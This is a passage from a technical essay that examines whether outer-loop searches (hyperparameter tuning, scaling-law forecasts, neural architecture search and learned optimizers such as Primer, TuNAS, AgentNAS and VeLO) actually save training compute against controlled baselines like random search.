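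The usual compromise is a truncated unroll. The outer loop runs $K$ inner steps, differentiates through only those steps, updates the outer parameters, and then continues the inner run from where it stopped. Memory falls from 4,000 copies to $K$, and the outer loop gets many updates per inner run. But the gradient is biased, because it leaves out any effect an outer parameter has after the window ends.

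Short windows favour settings that reduce the loss quickly, and a toy case shows how large this bias can be. Take a loss of $\tfrac12(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$, steep in one direction and shallow in the other, and start at $x = y = 1$. An outer loop that looks one step ahead picks a learning rate of about 1, which removes the steep part at once. Over 100 steps the best rate is about 1.9. At that rate the optimizer oscillates in the steep direction for a while but makes faster progress in the shallow one, and the final loss is less than a sixth of what a rate of 1 gives.

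Evolution strategies avoid differentiation. The outer loop adds a small random perturbation to the outer parameters, carries out the inner run, does it again with the perturbation reversed, and compares the losses. Averaged over many perturbations, this estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the objective, and the blurring tames the explosive slopes. It needs no stored history, but every pair takes two whole inner runs. Persistent evolution strategies make short windows possible without the truncation bias:

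1. Start $m$ copies of the inner run.
2. In each window, give copy $i$ a fresh perturbation of the outer parameters, with variance $\sigma^2$, and train it for $K$ steps from where its last window ended.
3. Record the copy's loss over the window, $L_i$, and the sum of all the perturbations it has received since its run began, $\xi_i$.
4. Update the outer parameters with the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \xi_i L_i$$

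If the formula used only the latest perturbation, it would bring the truncation bias back, since an earlier perturbation that affects today's loss would get no credit. The running sum restores that credit. With windows of 100 steps, a 4,000-step run yields 40 outer updates instead of one, and the estimate is right on average. It is also noisier, because after 40 windows the running sum has 40 times the variance of a single perturbation. (Strictly, the guarantee also requires the outer parameters to stay fixed during an inner run, and the outer loop changes them after every window.)

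Both kinds of evolution strategy become less efficient as the number of outer parameters, $d$, grows. Yom calculates that when noise dominates the measurements, estimating the gradient takes on the order of $d^2$ measurements, or 10¹⁸ for a billion parameters. Yom concludes that learning to learn must rely on random variation and selection, with an outer loop that controls very few parameters. The calculation is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because it rests on toy systems and because ordinary gradient descent already trains networks that learn new tasks from examples in their input.

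### Predicting results

A scaling law fitted to a series of small runs can predict the loss of a large inner run, so the large one doesn't have to be carried out. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, describes an example in the notes accompanying its model *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and the runs behind it used 300 times less compute than the large run.

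But a scaling law describes one design, so an outer loop would have to fit a new law for each candidate. Choosing the runs is also hard. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agent systems on 30 tasks where a standard power law had done poorly. When the agents were given the results of all the small experiments, their laws explained a median of 72–75% of the variation among larger runs. When they had to choose experiments and were charged the recorded compute for each, the medians fell to 24–57%, and the share of attempts that predicted no better than the average, or produced no score, rose from 11% to 32%. Agents that chose every experiment did as well as when they were given all the results, so the drop came from which experiments were chosen. The agents favoured runs that used little compute, and laws that agree on those runs can differ widely at scale.

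Even the fitting adds error. A popular method is to train models of several sizes with equal compute, fit a parabola to their losses and take the size at its minimum as the best. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that this gives biased answers even on noise-free synthetic data. Using published data for Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the bias would make the model too small, an error equivalent to 6.5% of a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP training budget.

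Meta-models of training go further by learning from thousands of past runs to predict a new run's outcome from its settings. Zhang, Wen and Ma's *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) introduced NCPL, which fine-tunes a language model to make these predictions. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) instead gave the records of past runs to TabPFN, an existing model for tabular data, without fine-tuning it. TabPFN made 1,905 predictions of final loss in 1.8 seconds on one GPU. Li and Liu estimate that fine-tuning NCPL for the same task takes 7 to 24 GPU-hours.

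The predictions work well for runs similar to those in the records, but less well for larger models. Li and Liu took 3,737 runs from a Marin sweep over seven optimizer settings, in 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. They hid one combination at a time, predicted its results from the other 23 and ranked the settings almost perfectly. In four other collections of runs, the errors in predicted final loss were 1.2 to 3.6 times as high for models larger than those in the records as for models of sizes the records covered.

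On 25 August 2026, they also froze a forecast of a 535-billion-parameter Marin run that was in progress. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. But their model used data from the first 4% of the run, which the scaling law did not. Without that data, its error was 0.079, higher than the scaling law's. Scoring also stopped at 15% of the run. The method looks useful for updating a forecast during training, but this result is weak evidence that a meta-model can replace large runs.

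The few seconds that prediction takes also don't include the compute used for the past runs. That compute counts toward an outer loop's search unless somebody needed the runs anyway. Li and Liu note that lower prediction error "alone does not establish compute savings", since nobody has yet compared whole searches on equal budgets.

### What a wrong ranking costs

An outer loop doesn't need accurate scores from its proxy, only the right order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ candidates by proxy and by full run, let $d_i$ be the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks, and calculate

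$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1.

A high rank correlation can mean little when few settings are compared. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, but it compared only five settings. In a ranking that short, 0.90 means that two neighbours swapped places, and a random order would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The study also found that learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look promising on the small model and cause overfitting on the large one, so a search on the small model could rank such a setting first.

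Zheng and colleagues provide better data. They drew 100 architectures at random, trained each in full and again under various proxies, and compared the rankings. The table shows the standard settings of DARTS, a well-known search method, and two proxies that Zheng and colleagues found by searching for good ones:

| Proxy | Layers | Epochs | Image width | GPU-hours per candidate | Rank correlation |
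|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE-1 | 6 | 10 | 16 pixels | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| BPE-2 | 16 | 30 | 16 pixels | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DARTS | 8 | 50 | 32 pixels | 1.38 | 0.57 |

None of the three proxies is very accurate, and the one that uses the most compute is not the most accurate. Choosing a proxy carefully can therefore save compute without losing accuracy, though testing a single proxy this way takes around 1,000 GPU-hours on average.

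To estimate roughly how much that matters, suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve and the proxy scores have correlation $r$ with it. The best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the one with the best proxy score is only $r$ times as far above it. At $r = 0.5$ that is 1.6 standard deviations, the same as fully training 12 random candidates and keeping the best. So the proxy search is worthwhile only if its 1,000 small runs use less compute than 12 full ones.

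The same calculation also compares the proxies. With 80 GPU-hours, a search can evaluate 1,000 candidates with BPE-1, about 145 with BPE-2 or 58 with DARTS, and the expected winners are 1.6, 1.7 and 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. With 800 GPU-hours, the figures are 1.9 for BPE-1 and 2.1 for BPE-2. The gain grows in proportion to the proxy's accuracy, but only with roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, $N$. A search that gets more compute should therefore use a good part of it on more accurate inner runs, which gives back some of the compute the proxy was meant to save.

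Choosing training data involves the same risk. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs and found rank correlations below 0.75 between small and large models when the small ones used standard learning rates. Choosing data by those rankings could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25, a substantial increase. Training the small models with much lower learning rates gave better rankings, so part of the problem was how people trained them.

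### Making learning rates transfer

A method or setting that wins on small runs can lose on large ones because of the difference in size. This is a failure of scale transfer. The learning rate is the best-understood case. In an ordinary image classifier, the best learning rate shifts by about a factor of ten as the width (the number of units per layer) grows from 256 to 8,192. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues explain why and offer a remedy called maximal update parametrization, or μP.

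The simplest example is a network that multiplies an input $x$ by $n$ numbers $U$ and combines the results using $n$ more numbers $V$, so that $f(x) = V^\top U x$. The entries of $U$ usually start at around 1 and those of $V$ at around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the initial output moderate at any width. One gradient step adds a multiple of $U$ to $V$, so the output gains a term proportional to $U^\top U$, which is a sum of $n$ squares and therefore roughly equal to $n$. A step that suits width 256 has 32 times the effect at width 8,192. Lowering the overall learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because it also slows the parts of a real network whose updates don't grow with width, such as the word embeddings, and they would then hardly learn.

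μP rescales each layer separately so that a step changes every layer's output by a similar amount at any width. In the example it starts $V$ at around $1/n$ and divides its learning rate by $n$, which cancels the growth. For a Transformer trained with the Adam optimizer, the learning rates of the hidden layers shrink in proportion to width, the output layer starts smaller, and the attention calculation gets a different divisor. After that, the procedure is to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

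To tune BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, the team tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy, training each for a tenth of the full number of steps. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, instead of 256 times, and the copied settings lowered BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. When the team copied settings without μP, training diverged.

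The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and a 40-million-parameter proxy. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with OpenAI's original settings, and its results across all the evaluations were comparable to those of OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version. By the break-even rule, a search that uses 7% of $C$ reduces total compute after one run if it saves more than 7% on that run. Matching a model twice the size trained on the same data would save about half the compute.

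The paper discloses two flaws in that comparison. The new baseline run mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions. The μP model kept diverging, so the team trained it with higher-precision arithmetic than the baseline. The μP model also did worse than the baseline on one test, LAMBADA, when given several worked examples. The flaws don't affect the finding that tuning took little compute, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the tuning.

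μP does not transfer dropout, weight decay or other regularization, since the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer across depth was less reliable than across width. The best scale for the initial weights shifted with depth, and in Transformers that normalize after each sublayer (post-norm), settings did not transfer across depth at all. Tuned settings may also fail on different data or tasks. Later work has filled some gaps. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extend transfer to the dimensions in their title. Marin used a recipe of this type for its 300-fold forecast, with an optimizer that makes weight decay unnecessary.

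For outer loops, the more important limit is that μP transfers settings only within one design. It makes comparisons between designs fairer by giving each a good learning rate at every size, but it can't predict which design will perform best at scale. Yang, Hu and colleagues call it a theoretical puzzle that the best settings stabilize at small widths while the loss keeps improving.

### Do small-scale findings hold up?

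Lourie and colleagues tested whether results from very small language models can predict those of larger ones. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model of 268 million. The outcome depended mostly on how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 they found no usable law, with 64 a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Smaller models are more sensitive to hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

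This helps careful researchers but is a problem for large automated searches, which have to repeat the tuning for every candidate architecture. At 34 million parameters, trying 256 configurations takes a quarter of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so tuning 1,000 candidates that thoroughly would take as much compute as 250 such runs. At 4 million parameters it would take only about four, but the laws become unreliable across such a large difference in model size. Lourie and colleagues found that beyond about a tenfold increase in size, comparisons between two designs depend on each law's estimated floor, and those estimates varied wildly from sample to sample.

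Their own case study shows the difficulty. They compared post-norm Transformers with pre-norm ones, which normalize before each sublayer. The field had taken about three years to settle on pre-norm. Their small runs, which together used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model, also favoured pre-norm. But that conclusion required judgement, and the researchers knew the accepted answer before they began. The fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two shared one.

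Marin's forecast is weaker evidence against this pessimism about extrapolation than it seems, because it predicted the loss of only one design. An outer loop has to predict the difference between two, which is harder. A design that saves 5% of compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 0.8%, and the total loss by a fraction of that. An error of 0.2% could hide the whole effect, unless the errors for the two designs cancelled.

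*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cites a study of models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in which the advantage of newer, matrix-based optimizers shrank as models grew. The rankings also changed with the length of training, so early stopping can mislead as much as small models can, since the optimizer that leads partway through may lose by the end. The survey recommends testing on a grid of model sizes and training lengths, which is sensible but multiplies the compute again. A grid of four sizes and four lengths needs 16 inner runs per candidate, and the largest runs use most of the compute.

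Researchers also disagree about what the small runs should measure. Lourie and colleagues assume that, with the training data fixed, two models with the same loss have the same capabilities, and in their experiments both kinds of Transformer followed the same trend on several simple tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that loss is a poor indicator of some skills, such as using information in the prompt. It also found that after training on web text, even models with 8 billion parameters scored near chance on reasoning tests, so equal scores on those tests show only that the tests can't distinguish between two architectures. It proposes training models on synthetic examples of the skill itself, which made differences between architectures measurable below 100 million parameters.

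If *Physics of Language Models* is right, a larger proxy is not always better, and researchers may learn more from a small run on a well-chosen task than from a big one on web text. But a person has to choose the task, and so decide which skills matter, before the outer loop starts.

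## Controlled tests of searched network architectures

The natural control for an outer loop is to draw candidates at random from the same search space, give them the same compute and check whether the outer loop finds anything better. In architecture search, the result has depended heavily on who designed the search space.

### The controller loop and its bill

In the version of NAS that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published in 2017, one neural network designs others:

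1. A small recurrent network, the controller, chooses the parts of a new network one at a time, each from a short list.
2. The computer trains the new network and measures its accuracy on validation images.
3. That accuracy is the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's parameters so that choices behind accurate networks become more likely.
4. The controller proposes the next network.

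Step 2 is the inner run. In this first version it kept 800 GPUs busy for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, got the bill down to 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, partly because their chips were faster. (They print both totals as GPU-hours, which is a slip.)

Their controller designed two small cells instead of a whole network, and people decided how to stack copies of them. One cell keeps the image's height and width, and the other halves them. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each input from a list of 13, and one of two ways to combine the results. That makes 50 choices and more than 10³⁶ possible pairs of cells. The search used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The team stacked more copies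 of the best cells it found for ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger pictures, and called the result NASNet.

AmoebaNet, from the same period, came from an evolutionary search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) report that this search took 3,150 GPU-days and that one full training run on CIFAR-10 takes about 4 GPU-hours. AmoebaNet's search therefore used roughly as much GPU time as 19,000 full runs, and the other search roughly as much as 12,000.

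On ImageNet, NASNet classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published hand-made network. SENet, a hand-made network still unpublished at the time, matched that accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with NASNet's 23.8 billion. On CIFAR-10, NASNet lowered the record error from 2.56% to 2.40%, but this result depended heavily on cutout, a training technique that blanks out patches of the training images. Without cutout, the large NASNet had an error of 2.97%, compared with 2.86% for a hand-made network of about the same size. Adding cutout to a small NASNet lowered its error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a drop of 0.76 points, while the new record was only 0.16 points below the old one.

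### Random search as the control

Zoph and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning search with random search, sampling equal numbers of architectures with each method and training each architecture for 20 epochs. The best network from reinforcement learning was over 1 percentage point more accurate than the best from random search, and the top 5 and top 25 networks from reinforcement learning were also better on average. Training for only 20 epochs may have favoured networks that learn quickly. The team still called random search "a difficult baseline to beat", and attributed its strength partly to a well-constructed search space.

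Other papers had used much weaker controls. One compared its method with a single random network, another with 24. Li and Talwalkar instead gave random search the same shortcuts as its rivals, in the search space of DARTS, the gradient-based method. One version used early stopping. It started every network at one epoch, kept the best quarter each round and got through more than 700 networks. The other used weight sharing to pick the best of 5,000 random networks, did this four times and trained the four finalists from scratch. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

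| Method | GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 random networks, trained in full | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% |

DARTS probably has a small real lead, since six separate runs of the weight-sharing random search averaged 2.92% error. NASNet and AmoebaNet have larger leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points over the best random result, but their searches took 200 to 325 times as many GPU-days and covered different spaces. PyramidNet, a larger hand-designed network, reached 2.31% in its best run with 26 million parameters, compared with 2 to 4 million for the networks in the table. But ProxylessNAS, a searched network, reached 2.08% with 5.7 million.

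The second task was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, with small recurrent networks. Random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.9 for the rerun of DARTS, but a repeat with other random seeds gave 56.5, so the small lead is weak evidence that random search is better. The LSTM, an old hand-made design, improved from 57.3 to 56.3 when an automatic search tuned only its hyperparameters, matching the published score of ENAS, a leading NAS method. Another hand-made variant reached 54.4, better than every searched network in the comparison.

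Li and Talwalkar also calculated the time each method used per architecture on CIFAR-10: 4 hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing. Weight sharing used 300 times less time per architecture than full training, yet the two random searches used nearly the same total compute. The weight-sharing version took 9.7 GPU-days, 6 of which went to training the four finalists. The finalists needed long runs because rankings from short runs were unreliable. In the DARTS rerun, the network that ranked first of the four finalists after 100 epochs was last after 600. Scoring more networks with the same shared weights would lower the 0.8-minute figure without making any individual score more reliable.

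One reply to these results is that CIFAR-10 is too small and the DARTS space too restricted for a good search to stand out. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), Bender, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Google, moved the contest to ImageNet and to networks for phones, which must run within a set time. Their method, TuNAS, combines a controller with weight sharing, and one search takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random networks. They compared it with the best of 20 and of 50 random networks that met the time limit, and repeated each whole search five times. Validation accuracy, in percent, came out as follows:

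| Search space | Possible designs | Average random network | Best of 20 | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Existing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| MobileNetV3-like | 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

TuNAS beat the best of 20 randomly sampled architectures by 0.9 to 2.5 points and the best of 50 by 0.9 to 2.0. Finding the best of 250 used roughly 8 to 17 times the compute of a TuNAS search, and the result was still worse. This is good evidence that a directed search can beat random sampling on a realistic problem, but TuNAS only matched the designs researchers already had.

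Bender and colleagues also found that implementation matters a lot. Two changes to how the shared weights train early in the search account for 0.6 of the points in the enlarged space, so a negative result elsewhere may just mean a badly tuned search. The reward was another hidden expense. Earlier rewards multiplied accuracy by a penalty for slowness, and the team typically had to run seven searches with different penalties before one produced a network with the right running time. TuNAS uses

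$$r = Q + \beta\left|\frac{T}{T_0} - 1\right|$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, $T$ the running time, $T_0$ the target and $\beta$ a negative number. Missing the target on either side lowers the reward, so a single search is enough.

The same team showed that better training accounted for some of the advantage earlier credited to architecture search. Their training settings raised the test accuracy of MobileNetV2, a hand-tuned network, from a published 72.0% to 73.3%. MnasNet, found by a search that trained thousands of candidates from scratch, stayed at 74.5%. Equal training cut MnasNet's lead from 2.5 percentage points to 1.2, and MnasNet is also slower than MobileNetV2.

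### Why the search space can carry most of the gain

The main explanation for all these results is in the column for the average random network, which scores 74.1% in the original ProxylessNAS space and 72.1% in the enlarged one. The spaces differ only in the number of filters per layer (how many features the layer computes). In the original space, these numbers are fixed by hand, close to the values that the MnasNet search had found, while in the enlarged space they can vary. Fixing them raises the average score by 2 points before any search begins, as much as TuNAS gains over the best of 20 random networks in the enlarged space.

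Experts who design a search space exclude bad networks in advance, which raises the average, narrows the spread and leaves less for a search to gain. The standard deviation among random networks is 0.8 points in the smallest space, 1.5 in the enlarged one and 1.7 in the largest. In all three, TuNAS found networks between 2.7 and 2.9 standard deviations above the average. So the search did about equally well relative to the spread of each space, and it gained more points over the average where experts had excluded fewer bad networks.

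The best of 250 random networks is only 1.8 to 1.9 standard deviations above the average, but it would be about 2.8 above if performance followed a bell curve. Very good networks are rarer than a bell curve implies, so sampling more networks at random is a poor use of compute.

Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 operations in NASNet's search space because they were common in the literature, and they took the idea of stacking repeated cells from successful hand-designed networks. Even a random network from that space therefore draws on years of human design work. If a paper compares the best network from its search only with older hand-designed networks, it credits the search with gains that come partly from the human design of the space.

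A bad restriction on the search can just as easily lower accuracy. When Bender and colleagues imposed a simple doubling rule for filter numbers and searched again over everything else, test accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 73.5% or 74.0%, depending on the version of the rule. When they let TuNAS choose the filter numbers, it reached 75.3%. The last result is the most favorable in the set to the reading of the bitter lesson that supports nested loops, because search replaced hand-set knowledge without losing accuracy.

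### Primer, a search with fewer built-in assumptions

In the 2021 Primer search, So and colleagues removed most of the restrictions. Each candidate was a program built from 39 low-level operations, including addition, squaring, cosine, matrix multiplication and convolution, with no ready-made attention layer. Evolution started from a Transformer, as in the Evolved Transformer search, but random edits could delete, insert, swap or alter single instructions.

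Each candidate's score was its perplexity after a fixed training time, nominally 24 hours on one TPU v2. A seven-hour proxy and a version of successive halving with four checkpoints together cut compute about 21-fold. Because the training time was fixed instead of the number of steps, a change that doubled the time per step but needed only a third as many steps would count as an improvement. The Evolved Transformer search had compared candidates at equal steps. Its winner, retested on language modelling with 110 million parameters, needed slightly more compute than the plain Transformer.

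Two changes produced most of Primer's gain:

- **Squared ReLU.** The Transformer that Primer started from applies a function called ReLU in its feed-forward layers, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Primer then squares the result.
- **A small convolution in attention.** For every token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, which determine what the token looks for in earlier tokens and what it passes on. Primer blends each of these with its counterparts from the two preceding tokens, using learned weights.

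The other changes in the winning program had mixed results. Sharing weights between queries and keys generally hurt performance. A much wider feed-forward layer helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. One addition could not handle texts of varying length, and one instruction multiplied values by −1.12 to no effect. So and colleagues carried out the last stage of the search by hand, testing the changes one by one in two codebases. They recommended a Transformer with only the two changes described above, which did about as well as the full program.

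How much compute Primer saves depends on the comparison. With 537 million parameters, the chip time needed to reach two levels of perplexity was:

| Perplexity reached | Original T5 | T5 with known hand-made improvements | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 hours | 4,600 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 hours | 8,300 hours |

The headline saving, a factor of 4.2, comes from comparing Primer with the original T5 in the top row. Previously published improvements to T5 alone give a factor of 3.4, and Primer adds only a further factor of about 1.2. At the harder target, Primer's advantage over the improved T5 is a factor of 2. Primer therefore saves 17% or 50% against the improved T5, depending on the target. This raises the break-even point from about 8 MWh of training to 36 or 12 MWh respectively, which is still modest for a language model.

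The factor grows with the target because a model of fixed size improves ever more slowly, so the baseline needs a great deal of extra training for its last gains. So and colleagues acknowledge that a team could inflate the ratio by training the baseline longer than necessary, and they copied T5's published settings to avoid this. They also compared models at the best size for each budget, from 23 to 385 million parameters. There, the loss $l$ follows

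$$l = a\,c^{-k}$$

where $c$ is training compute and $a$ and $k$ are constants. The designs share roughly the same $k$ and differ in $a$, so on a logarithmic plot their lines run parallel. A better design then needs $c/b$ instead of $c$, with the same factor $b$ at every scale, and saves $c(1 - 1/b)$. In other words, scale transfer held over this range, and the saving grew in proportion to the budget.

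In the largest test, which used 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a Transformer's perplexity with a third of the compute. On 27 language tasks, it did better on five, worse on one and about the same on 21. The baseline in this test lacked some of the hand-made improvements, so the search probably contributed less than the full threefold saving.

The search used about 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 7% of the 2.96 × 10²² FLOP used to train the 1.9-billion-parameter Transformer once. Cutting that training compute by two thirds would save 9.2 times as much compute as the search used. Checking the new design took two large pretraining runs, one for each design compared, which together used nearly 28 times as much compute as the search.

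The carbon figures understate this return because, as with the Evolved Transformer, the search and the pretraining used different electricity grids. So and colleagues estimate that the search emitted 2.06 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and the two pretraining runs together emitted 29.26 tonnes, which would make the saving only 4.7 times the search's emissions. The search ran on old TPU v2 chips in Georgia, at 0.336 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and the pretraining ran on more efficient TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma, at 0.055 kg.

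The total for the pretraining runs also looks wrong. The inputs listed for it (two runs of 71,800 chip-hours at 343 watts, 8% overhead and the Oklahoma grid) give 2.9 tonnes, a tenth of the printed figure. If those inputs are right, using Primer for one run saves about 1 tonne, half of what the search emitted. It also saves about three times the energy and nine times the compute that the search used.

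The largest models in these tests were about 100 times smaller than the full GPT-3. On a different kind of model, which reads a whole text and fills in blanks, Primer's changes did only about as well as the hand-made improvements.

### Language models as designers

By 2026, language models had taken over part of the work. According to Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, most earlier NAS research stayed with the same narrow spaces of image-classification cells, and language models entered mainly as a source of edits or new candidates inside a search loop. Their own system, AgentNAS, also has a language model draw up the search space:

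1. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes architectures with their training settings, sees the results and proposes more, for up to 160 evaluations.
2. It rewrites the best network as a scaffold with up to 20 slots, and supplies up to eight alternative modules for each.
3. A conventional evolutionary search looks for the best combination, with up to 160 further evaluations.

Each evaluation runs 30% of the planned training and takes at most one hour on a consumer graphics card. Evaluating the candidates for one task therefore takes at most 320 GPU-hours, or about 13 GPU-days. This total excludes the full training of eight finalists after each search and the charges for the language model.

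AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which range from classifying heart recordings to predicting the winner of a chess game. The baselines were standard hand-designed image networks, expert designs for particular tasks, conventional NAS methods and einspace, a 2024 search over a very broad hand-written space. They did not include another search driven by a language model. Jeong and colleagues took nearly all the baseline numbers from the original papers, which used different training procedures. When they retrained the AgentNAS networks with einspace's settings, the networks still beat einspace on four of the six tasks tested, so better training explains only part of the lead.

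The main results also come from single runs. On one task, classifying images projected onto a sphere, AgentNAS reported an error of 38.7%, but the average over ten runs was 45.2%. The best published baseline was 48.2%.

Most of the gain came before the conventional search started. The network from step 1 alone beat the best published baseline on 10 of the 17 tasks. In ten runs on each of six tasks, step 3 significantly improved the results on three and made the average slightly worse on the other three. Random search and evolution within the slots each did better on three tasks. On a task built from tiled CIFAR-10 images, the best of 160 random tries in the language model's search space had an error of 11.3%, compared with 69.1% for the best of 1,000 random tries in einspace's search space.

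So most of the gain still comes from the search space, as it did in 2019, but a language model can now design that space for each new task. This fits the train-bigger reading of the bitter lesson fairly well, because one very large ordinary training run produced a general system that replaces hand-made search spaces. But the knowledge came partly from published human designs, and the 13 GPU-days exclude the compute used to train the language model. Weaker models sometimes failed at step 2 and produced defective modules. Jeong and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized tasks, with no generative models, so it is unknown whether the method could improve a large language model's architecture.

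## Controlled tests of learned optimizers and learned reinforcement-learning rules

Every training run needs an update rule, whereas a searched architecture saves compute only for people who want that kind of network. If an outer loop found a better update rule, almost all later training could count towards $n$ in the break-even rule, which in theory makes the optimizer the best target for an outer loop. But the update rule would then have to work on networks, data and run lengths that weren't included in the outer loop.

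### Replacing Adam's formula with a network

Adam has been the standard hand-designed optimizer for about a decade. It keeps two running averages for each parameter. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write the rule for a matrix of parameters $W$ with gradient $G$ as follows (leaving out a small correction for the first steps):

$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) G_t, \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) G_t^2$$

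$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \frac{M_t}{\sqrt{V_t} + \epsilon}$$

$M$ averages the gradient over recent steps, and $V$ averages its square. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ makes a parameter with consistently tiny gradients move about as far per step as one with consistently large gradients. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

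A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a small neural network. For each parameter, the network takes in the gradient, its running averages and similar statistics, and outputs the change to make. The same network is used for every parameter, so it can train a model of any size. The outer loop sets the network's own weights, usually with evolution strategies. It draws a training task, such as a small image classifier with its data, uses pairs of opposite perturbations to estimate which way the weights should move, and repeats this with other tasks many thousands of times.

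Each example in this outer loop is a whole training task, which is the main reason meta-training is hard to scale. Metz and colleagues point out that people cannot collect training tasks from the internet the way they collect text, and using each task requires an inner training run.

### VeLO

VeLO, a 2022 optimizer from Google, was the largest attempt to scale meta-training. The network that updates individual parameters runs once per parameter at every step, so it has to be tiny, with two hidden layers of four units each. Its weights are generated by a much larger recurrent network that runs only once per weight matrix. The larger network takes in the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, which lets VeLO learn its own learning-rate schedule.

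The meta-training tasks included image classifiers, Transformers, autoencoders and even other learned optimizers, with random alterations to add variety. Their running times differed by a factor of more than 1,000, so Metz and colleagues sampled quick tasks more often and began with short runs on small problems. Each inner run went to completion and was scored by its final loss. Truncated runs would have used much less compute, but the team found that aiming for the final loss gave better models than aiming for the average loss during the run. Meta-training used 1,000 to 4,000 chips for about four weeks, with 10,000 to 40,000 tasks in each batch.

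*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that the total, about 4,000 TPU-months, is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. This estimate is probably high. If the chips were TPU v4s, which peak at 275 trillion FLOP per second, 4,000 months at full speed would come to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nine times GPT-3's training compute. At the usual utilization of 30–50%, it would be three to five times.

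Metz and colleagues built a test set of 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They reported that VeLO, with no tuning, beat Adam with the best of 15 learning rates on every task. On about half the tasks, Adam needed over 40,000 steps to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000, and on 14% it needed over 160,000. VeLO also usually beat a variant of AdamW tuned with 1,000 trials per task. These comparisons are based on step counts, so they exclude the extra arithmetic in each VeLO step.

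If VeLO saved 10% of the compute on each large run, it would take 100 GPT-3-sized runs to recover the compute used to train it, assuming that training used ten times as much as GPT-3, or 30 to 50 runs on the lower estimate. But according to Moudgil and colleagues, VeLO failed to generalize beyond about 600 million parameters, so it could not be used for the large runs that would have recovered its compute fastest.

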